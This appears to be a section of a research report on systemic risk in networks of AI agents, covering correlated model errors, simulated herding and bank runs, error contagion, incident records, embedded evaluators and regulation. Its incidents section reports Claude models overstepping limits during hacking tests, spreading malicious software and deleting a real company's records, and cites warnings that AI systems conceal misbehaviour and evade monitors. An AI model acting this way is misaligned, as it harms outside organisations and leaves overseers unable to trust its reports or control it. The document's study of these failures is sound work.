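An operator who builds agents on several models hopes that the models will fail at different times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company picked the same wrong answer more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies.

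Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known answer. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The correlation was 0.20 for five smaller open-weight models, which were right 66% of the time on average.

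A formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use shows what such a correlation means:

chance that both are wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 8% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64% of questions. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 0.64% + 0.56 × 7.36% = 4.8%, more than seven times as many. Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). By that measure, the three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8.

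Using models from several companies did little to make errors more independent, as Ross and colleagues' results had suggested. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three models from Google. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But a majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so the extra independence came with lower accuracy.

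Gorbett and colleagues found that a lower correlation may not reduce shared mistakes much. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and used two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models were wrong fairly often, so about half of their shared mistakes were coincidences that diversity can't remove. In the example with 8% error rates, correlation accounts for 4.1 of the 4.8 points, so independent errors would help an operator with accurate models much more.

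Similar results appear in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of the correlation between models is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Leaked answers don't explain the correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which was still 0.78 without the questions that models might have seen in training. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.83 between their average errors on each question. The correlation was 0.69 after removing a tendency common to very large and very small quantities.

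*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception, a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. It is also uncertain whether the problem is growing. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), a measure of agreement between models rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026, but the newer models in the sample were also more often large commercial ones. An operator would do better to test its own work on the models it plans to use, for example by giving each model the same 1,000 invoices and recording which invoices it misreads.

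The tail floor in Nagaraj and Lee's model depends on how often all the agents fail together, and the average correlation between pairs of agents can badly understate that rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, across 67 models, the rate at which every model failed on open-ended maths, coding and science questions was 2.5 to 8.3 times what pairwise correlation implied. On multiple-choice tests, almost no question was answered wrongly by every model.

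*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a figure that fits the model more directly. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. If each wrong judgement counts as one unit of harm, every judge failed on all of the worst 5% of items, so the expected shortfall is at its maximum. However, when nine models all disagree with an answer key, the key is sometimes wrong. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error* flagged 5.5% of its questions as possible mistakes in the key. Removing them made little difference to that paper's results, but a similar share of bad answers could explain many of the 51 items.

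### Whether agents follow one another

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment from 2009 in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the majority is herding. In the first version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so following the hint is always best. In the second, the price adjusts more slowly, so a series of purchases can contain information that the price doesn't yet reflect, and copying can be profitable.

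Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. On average, the AI agents followed their own hints in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. In the first version, the models ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3 70B, and two of the four were below the professionals.

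Hansen and Lee (2026) also report what happened in the second version when the prompt told the agents when herding would be most profitable:

| Decision | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint, good or bad | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one hint, would not trade on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Traded against the majority | 2% | 0% | 7% |
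| Would not trade on either hint | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 4% | 0% | 5% |

The professionals herded in only about 6% of decisions. Most of the gap between them and the AI agents came from professionals choosing not to trade, so the experiment is weaker evidence about herding than it appears from the headline figures.

Not herding was also often a mistake. Copying the majority would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of the agents' decisions, but they never did it. In one case the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded before. With the earlier trades taken into account, the values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so it should have bought either way.

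The change in the last column came from explicit guidance, not from a stronger incentive. When Hansen and Lee told the agents that each unit of profit was worth £1 million, the agents still followed their own hints 95% of the time. The guidance raised their average expected payoff from 3.8 to 15.0 and roughly doubled its standard deviation. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents such guidance, so the 97% figure is weak evidence that real trading agents won't herd.

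Small changes in presentation also affected the agents' behaviour. They followed their hints 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours.

Liu, commenting on the paper at a conference, asked what would count as private information for a real AI trader, since almost everything it can read is public. Agents that ignored the crowd in the experiment acted on different hints, but in a real market they might all ignore the crowd and still make the same trade because they had read the same news. Liu also pointed out that the human results are from before 2009 and suggested that finance professionals who help train the models may have taught them not to herd.

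Other experiments have found more human-like behaviour. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders in simulated markets reproduce many patterns found in studies of people. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes a test in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models were always right when they answered alone, but they began to choose the wrong line after reading that a group had chosen it, especially if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" rather than "kids" or "chatbots".

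### Simulated bank runs

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, studied situations in which one agent's caution directly harms the others. In their bank-run simulation, 15 AI depositors have a total of 15 units in a bank. The bank has 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit if held to the end and 0.85 if sold early. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit deposited, while one who stays gets 1.114 if the bank survives. In each of up to 12 rounds, the agents see the bank's latest figures and report how likely they are to withdraw, and the simulation draws their decisions from those probabilities.

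Once the cash runs out, paying one unit to a depositor costs the bank 1.131 / 0.85 = 1.33 units of future value but removes only 1.114 units of debt. The bank becomes insolvent when withdrawals exceed 8.48 units. A depositor who is still waiting at that point recovers about 0.84 per unit, so waiting is worthwhile only if the bank has at least roughly a 60% chance of surviving.

Fu and colleagues also simulated a borrower whose eight lenders decide at different times whether to renew their loans, and a crowdfunding project that needs 14 of 15 possible pledges. They tested GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3-flash, Qwen3.8-flash, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and MiniMax-M3, with five runs per model in each setting. They then repeated the runs with three ways for agents to promise not to withdraw:

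| Arrangement | Bank failed | Borrower failed |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements | 27 of 35 (77%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| The bank or borrower pays agents to stay | 16 of 35 (46%) | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| The bank or borrower asks for unpaid promises | 10 of 35 (29%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Agents form their own coalition | 9 of 35 (26%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |

The crowdfunding project failed in only 8 of 35 runs without agreements. Backers get their money back if the project doesn't launch, so one agent's hesitation does the others little harm.

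The coalition's success is partly mechanical, because members of the simulated coalition can't withdraw until they complete a slow exit procedure. If members lock in 6.52 of the 15 units and stay, the remaining depositors can't withdraw enough to make the bank insolvent. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. They also affected agents outside them, whose reported chance of withdrawing stayed near 20%, compared with a rise toward 53% in runs without agreements. All nine remaining bank failures involved the two GPT models, so coalitions may do nothing for some models even if they work for most.

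Fu and colleagues chose figures for which the bank can survive but can easily fail, so the 77% failure rate is not an estimate of how often AI depositors would bring down a real bank. They also tested four of the models with more favourable figures, including higher returns and a third more cash. The bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs, so the result is not confined to one finely balanced case.

Two details of the design also encourage runs. The prompt reminds agents that heavy withdrawals may indicate more risk. The simulation also uses each agent's reported probability of withdrawing to draw a decision every round, so even small probabilities add up. If every depositor reported a 7% chance of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds, about 58% would eventually withdraw, enough to make the bank insolvent. The agents' reports rose far above 7%, so this effect can't explain most of the failures, but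 asking for a yes or no might have produced fewer failures.

With five runs per model, the results for any one model are very uncertain. A bank that failed in all five runs could have a true survival rate as high as 43%. Every agent in a run also used the same model, so it isn't clear how much of the collapse came from agents reacting to each other and how much from identical agents making the same choice. Showing each agent a recorded history from a calm bank, like the recorded messages in the earlier test of linked agents, would separate the two effects. Mixing models within a run would also help.

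*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) examined how withdrawals spread between banks. It simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, based on the events of March 2023. In a run with AI depositors that the paper reports in detail, GPT-4.1-mini made the decisions for 50 depositors at each bank. Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic failed after losing 40%, while the safer bank lost 6% and survived. The researchers scripted much of Silicon Valley Bank's decline, so the later results at the other two banks are more informative.

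In a larger set of simulations, they switched the channels between banks on and off, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Active channels | First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News of the first bank's trouble raises fears about the second | 5% |
| Depositors read each other's posts | 5% |
| Some depositors have accounts at both banks | 20% |
| Shared depositors and posts | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

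The separate effects add up to 30%, compared with 85% for all three together. Testing one kind of link at a time would therefore have greatly underestimated the danger, much as testing one failed supplier at a time did in the simulations of Ecuador's firms.

Rajan and Ruaño also report a tipping point at a news-channel strength of about 0.10, below which First Republic usually survives. This claim is less convincing, because the table shows First Republic failing in 65% of runs with the news channel switched off. They found the same general pattern when they replaced the language model with a simple formula, which suggests that the pattern comes more from the structure of the simulation than from how AI agents behave.

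### Why agents can ignore the crowd and still cause a run

Hansen and Lee's agents almost never followed the crowd, while most of the banks in Fu and colleagues' experiment collapsed. These results are compatible because a bank run doesn't require imitation. In Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, the asset is worth 0 or 100 whatever anyone does, so other traders' decisions matter only as evidence of its value. In a bank run, each withdrawal reduces what is left for everyone else. An agent that doesn't tend to copy others may therefore withdraw because it infers that earlier withdrawals have weakened the bank.

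The agents in the two experiments also had different information. Each trader had a private hint, which gave it a reason to act differently from the others. The depositors all saw the same figures for the bank, apart from their own balances, so they had little reason to disagree. The experiments used different generations of models too, and nobody has run both with the same models.

A single number for how much a model defers to its peers is unlikely to apply in every situation. DeepSeek's bank survived all five runs without agreements, but its borrower failed in all five. An operator would have to measure deference for each kind of task, with the same instructions and information the agents have when deployed.

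### How errors pass from one agent to another

The correlation between models' errors also affects how likely a checking agent is to miss another agent's mistake. If two models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is p + ρ(1 − p). With an error rate of 8% and the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, this is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 60%. If the errors were independent, it would be 8%.

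Suppose each agent that accepts a false claim passes it to three others, which check it before passing it on. If each of them has a 60% chance of accepting the claim, an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 will do so, and the claim can spread through a large part of the network. If the chance is 8%, this average, called the branching ratio, is 0.24, and the claim soon dies out. This is only a rough guide, because the models in that study judged the same material separately and did not check each other's work. Real errors could spread more easily, since claims that have already passed one check are the kind these models tend to accept.

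The arrangement of the agents also matters. If they answer separately and then vote, the others will usually outvote an agent that makes an unusual mistake, but a mistake shared by many agents can become the group's answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

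If agents see each other's answers before giving their own, even a mistake they didn't initially share can spread, as the line-length test shows. Collecting separate answers first prevents that kind of conformity but doesn't correct errors that the models share from the start.

An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the mistake. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, but the check could prove only that at least 11% were.

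How far malicious instructions spread between agents depends on the attack, the agents' permissions and the checks between them. Attackers can also change their methods after a test, so an operator who measures a branching ratio of 0.8 for one known attack shouldn't conclude that other attacks will die out too.

### Whether agents defer more under stress

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, deference creates a joint risk only if it rises under stress, and none of these experiments tests that directly. The closest is *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), which varied how uncertain the models were. At low and medium uncertainty, the models gave too little weight to all the evidence. At high uncertainty, they gave too much weight to public signals, with a coefficient above 1.55, compared with 0.81 for private ones. To the extent that stress makes agents uncertain, this supports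 the conjecture that deference rises under stress, but the experiment did not vary time pressure or the severity of a crisis.

The bank runs can't settle the question either. Agents became more likely to withdraw as the run went on, but the bank was also getting weaker, so they could have withdrawn more often without becoming more cautious.

A direct test would keep the facts constant and change only what the other agents do and how much pressure the agent is under. Researchers could ask an agent to approve or reject the same doubtful payments, telling it either that all its peers had approved them or that none had. If it approves 50% of the payments when none of its peers did and 60% when all of them did, its deference is the difference, 0.1. If the figures are 20% and 80% when the agent has only a few seconds to decide, its deference has risen to 0.6. Repeating the test with several AI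 models would show whether they all become more deferential under the same conditions, as the theoretical model assumes.

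## What can be observed about agents in use

Researchers choose the situations they put agents in, so experiments can't show how often those situations arise in practice or which companies' agents deal with each other. Somebody has to keep records of agents in use to find that out. Bank supervisors lacked many of the records they needed in 2008 and spent years building them.

### The records that finance built after 2008

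Supervisors struggled to trace Lehman Brothers' dealings partly because many of its contracts were derivatives, whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a bond. Two firms would negotiate each derivative privately and record it only in their own books. In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that firms should report these contracts to central databases called trade repositories. In the European Union both sides must report each contract, so a supervisor can compare the two reports and find errors.

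Supervisors also asked for more detailed regulatory returns, the standard forms on which firms regularly report what they own and owe. Together with the company identifiers described earlier, these records cover different parts of the system:

| Record | What supervisors can measure with it | Closest equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory returns | Each firm's total exposures, in a common format | Usage reports, which each developer designs for itself |
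| Trade repositories | Who has contracts with whom, and for how much | Logs that model providers, deploying companies and tool owners keep separately |
| Legal Entity Identifiers | Which contracts belong to the same company or group | Proposals for agent identifiers |

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) contains the kind of measurement that such data allow. A conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and bond yields, and some hedge funds were selling. The Bank reported that the funds had cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, to £74 billion. It also knew that a small number of funds were following similar strategies, and that the most indebted of them had large positions in American and European government bonds too. Supervisors measured this common exposure while the crisis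 was still going on.

Gaps in the data can lead to large losses. Archegos, an investment firm that failed in March 2021, had bet heavily on the same few shares through contracts with several banks. Each bank could see its own contracts but not the others', and the banks together lost more than $10 billion. US rules requiring firms to report such contracts took effect only later that year.

### Logs, usage reports and public platforms

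A single task can leave records in several places. Suppose that, in the hospital-supply network described earlier, one company's agent orders bandages from another's. The foundation model's provider has the model's input and output text. The first company has its agent's instructions and permissions, the second has the order it received, and a bank has the payment record. Nobody has all four, and they would be hard to match without a shared identifier.

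Developers publish some statistics from their own logs. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls, which are a model's requests to use software. About 73% appeared to come from agents with a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible.

These figures would help estimate the expected harm from one agent with Nagaraj and Lee's formula, since they bear on how often people check and how much damage they can repair. They are much less useful for a network because Anthropic examined each call separately and didn't try to group calls by agent. The figures therefore can't show which agents pass work to each other.

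Public platforms let researchers observe interactions between agents. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, anyone can read the posts and map who replies to whom. But the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of nearly 90 each, and that people could post while posing as agents. A researcher who treated every account as a separate agent would greatly overestimate the size of the network. The posts also don't show which model an agent runs on or what it has permission to do. A map of replies therefore shows where contagion could spread, but not which agents have common exposures or how much harm a message could cause.

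### What published incidents reveal

The most detailed evidence about harm comes from developers' accounts of their own failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

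The incidents contain some evidence of common exposure. They involved four different Claude models, but one outside firm had built all the tests, so counting them as four independent failures would miss the shared supplier. Replacing one Claude model with another would not have corrected the configuration mistake. The incidents contain no evidence of contagion between agents, so they can't help estimate a branching ratio. Each run involved one agent working alone for 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents.

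Even the cause of an incident can be hard to record, because the first explanation may later need correcting. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had continued recklessly. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

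OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures in a model trained to work on very long tasks. Staff saw the failures during limited internal use, after existing tests had failed to reveal them, and OpenAI suspended access to the model. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. OpenAI's agents may have behaved worse in those months, or the company may just have looked harder for failures.

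Anthropic's pre-release tests also gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Both companies discovered important failures by examining what their models had done, which is a strong argument for keeping good records even when testing is thorough.

### Why incidents don't give a rate of harm

A rate of harm is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of activity. Published incidents provide neither number.

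The incident rate depends on which activity is counted. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000 runs. It later searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. By then it knew of four incidents, and the wider search found no others as serious, so the rate was one per 120 million records. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although both describe nearly the same events. Neither rate applies to ordinary customer use, because these models were working without the usual safeguards and had instructions to attack something. Anthropic also warned that the first three incidents were not a controlled comparison, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

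The number of harmful events is uncertain because some go unnoticed. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. In the larger search, an automatic filter flagged 9.2 million records and a Claude model reviewed them. This search found all four known incidents again, but a Claude reviewer may overlook some of the same things as the Claude models it reviews. Anthropic also found that one of its new types of monitor would have missed the most serious incident.

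Agents might also tamper with the evidence. Anthropic found no concealment in the four incidents, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour. METR wants companies to protect their recording tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

Undetected incidents make companies hard to compare. Suppose Company X has 100 incidents and detects 20% of them, while Company Y has 40 and detects 75%. If both publish everything they find, X reports 20 and Y reports 30, so Y looks worse even though it had fewer incidents. A supervisor who penalised companies for the number of incidents they reported would also give them a reason to stop looking for incidents.

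Comparing two separate searches of the same records can help estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. Suppose one search finds 30 incidents and another finds 40, with 24 in common. The second search found 24 of the first search's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all incidents, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two searches together found 46, so about four remain. The method assumes that the searches miss incidents independently. If two AI reviewers tend to overlook the same incidents, the estimate will be too low.

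Even a perfect record may contain no failures of a whole network. If a network has run for 1,000 days without one, the daily chance of failure could still be as high as 0.3%, or roughly one failure a year. At that rate, a network would have about a 5% chance of running 1,000 days without failing. Nearly three years without a failure is therefore consistent with a wide range of tail floors in Nagaraj and Lee's model.

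Incidents are more useful as scenarios for tests. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents in a simulation and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Like bank stress test results, these figures estimate what happens if the scenario occurs, so they don't require a figure for total activity. They are uncertain because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

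### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now see much more than the companies publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

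In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions still mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

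In the same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their assignments are narrower:

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
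| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the company's monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

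Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

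The comparison with bank examiners reasonably describes where the evaluators sit, but a bank can't choose its examiners or redact their findings, because the examiners' authority comes from the law. Examiners also report to a supervisor that sees other banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve could compare loan losses at 19 banks because it had examiners in all of them. Anthropic intends to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, which might narrow the difference in authority.

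The larger problem for judging a network is that evaluators see one company at a time. An evaluator inside Anthropic can study a Claude agent's side of an exchange with an agent that runs on an OpenAI model, but not the other side. The banks that dealt with Archegos had the same partial view. The closest thing to a view across companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for it. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its confidential information METR could publish. The public report makes the companies easier to compare, but it doesn't record how their agents affect each other.

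Many of the companies that deploy agents are not AI developers. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, points out that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. In the hospital-supply network, the five supply companies choose that software and the agents' permissions, and evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI would not see either.

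### What European law calls systemic risk

A legal definition of systemic risk matters for measurement because it determines who has to collect data and about what. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare the definitions in several European laws:

| Law | Where it locates systemic risk | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board (2010) | The financial system | A disruption could do serious harm to the EU's internal market and the wider economy |
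| Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| AI Act | The most advanced general-purpose AI models | "High-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations |

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale to products built on the model. Hacker and colleagues argue that this contradicts decades of research on finance, which looks for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions. A small model that many hospitals and power companies rely on could fall outside the definition. A model could also stop counting as systemic when newer ones overtake it, even if people use it as before.

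Under one proposal, systemic risk can arise at four levels: one widely used model, several models that fail together, a model built into a large platform, or a model built into an institution such as a court or a bank. The AI Act deals mainly with the first. In the hospital-supply network, the provider of an advanced shared model would have to assess that model's risks. If the model were below the threshold, the provider would normally have no such duty, although a fault would still affect 40 of the 60 agents. Either way, the Act's systemic-risk rules would not require anyone to assess how the five companies' agents affect each other.

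The Act's approach has practical advantages, and Hacker and colleagues accept several of them. A threshold spares small companies a heavy burden, makes it clear who has to comply, and lets regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. Hacker and colleagues object to presenting that choice as a definition of systemic risk. A model also has a provider who can test it before release and correct it afterwards, whereas a network spanning several companies has no owner on whom the law could place that duty. Regulating models is therefore a sensible way to reduce common exposure, though it does much less to reduce contagion.

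The criticism that the Act misses interaction is also slightly too strong. The Code of Practice accompanying its rules for general-purpose models asks providers to consider whether a model might collude or conflict with other AI systems. But each provider assesses only its own model, so the bottom-up problem that Borio described in banking remains. The risks that the Code requires every provider to assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, all of which a provider can study one model at a time.

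The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Hacker and colleagues note that the Act's computing threshold is already under scrutiny, partly because developers can now improve models in ways that need less computing power. A revised threshold could cover different models but would still apply to each model separately.

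### What financial authorities have measured

Financial authorities have more experience with systemic risk than AI regulators do, and several have begun to discuss agents. In its March 2026 record, a Bank of England committee concluded that there was little evidence of financial firms using advanced AI in ways that would create systemic risk. Firms rarely used it for core decisions such as lending or trading, partly because they considered it too unpredictable. The committee expected this to change, perhaps quickly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. It was concerned that a firm might profit from using agents while harming others, for example through more payment fraud or sharper market movements.

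The Bank is also running its own tests. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports on a letter to Parliament in which the Bank denied that it was waiting to see what happened. The Bank described scenario analysis and simulations, and work with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading, including whether they would herd. Simulations of this kind could measure how test agents react to one another, but not how many real agents trade in a market or which models they share.

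The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has concentrated on what individual firms should do. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* describes 12 practices that the board proposed in June 2026 and has since finalised. They cover governance, the management of AI systems from development to retirement, cybersecurity and reliance on outside suppliers. Most of the practices are microprudential, since a firm could follow them without knowing what any other firm's agents were doing. Those on suppliers come closest to addressing common exposure, because many firms may depend on the same supplier. Another FSB report, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025), examined how authorities track firms' use of AI.

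In a November 2025 speech, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve noted that at least seven speeches by its governors in the previous year had "AI" in the title (Barr, 2025). That February, he had given one of the most specific warnings, that agents instructed to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation and feed bubbles and crashes, as InvestmentNews reported. This was a prediction, not based on measurements. The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), likewise used known features of AI, such as its speed and the similarity of models, to infer how it could worsen a crisis.

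These authorities have so far warned about interaction between agents or planned to study it, but have not measured it among agents in use. Hansen and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve system, measured how agents respond to each other's trades, but only in a laboratory.

In 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority are repeating their joint survey of firms' use of AI. An easy next step would be to ask which foundation model each firm's agents run on and what those agents can do without approval. The answers would give a first estimate of common exposure. Estimating contagion would require firms to say whose agents their own agents deal with, which many may not know.

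## Whether the tools can measure what a network is able to do

### Why abilities don't add up like losses

A supervisor could measure every loss in a network of agents and still not know what the agents could accomplish together. Most of the financial tools measure losses, and losses combine differently from abilities. Expected shortfall, for example, belongs to a class that economists call coherent risk measures. One condition for membership is:

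risk of A and B together ≤ risk of A + risk of B

The joint expected shortfall of the two imaginary banks in the first section could never exceed $34 million, the sum of their separate figures. A combined value at risk can exceed the sum of the separate values, which economists regard as a defect. For example, two independent loans that each have a 4% chance of losing $100 both have a 5% value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the pair's value at risk is $100.

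The condition assumes that the joint loss is the sum of the two separate losses. When members interact, even the danger can exceed that sum, as it did in the simulations of Ecuador's economy when certain pairs of firms failed together.

Agents often work together because the group can do more than the sum of what its members can do alone. Suppose a task needs three skills and each of three agents has a different one. The first agent hands its work to the second and the second to the third, and each handover succeeds 90% of the time. Every agent and every pair scores 0%, so a tester who added up the separate scores would predict 0% for the group. The three together score 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

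The group's score also depends on how reliably the agents hand work to each other, which is not a property of any single agent. If each handover succeeded only 30% of the time, the group would score 9%. A better messaging standard could then raise the score to 81% without changing any agent, and repeating the tests on single agents would not detect the improvement.

### What ordinary activity can hide

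Logs record events, but capability is the best result that any arrangement of the agents could achieve, including arrangements that nobody has tried.

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of capability on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that had more than two million members by then. They counted the site as collectively intelligent if the group did better than its best member working alone. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, posted tasks at three levels: hard reasoning problems, questions that required combining information from several agents, and simple exercises such as counting in turn. The group did far worse than a single leading model on the reasoning problems. Most posts in the other two tests got no reply.

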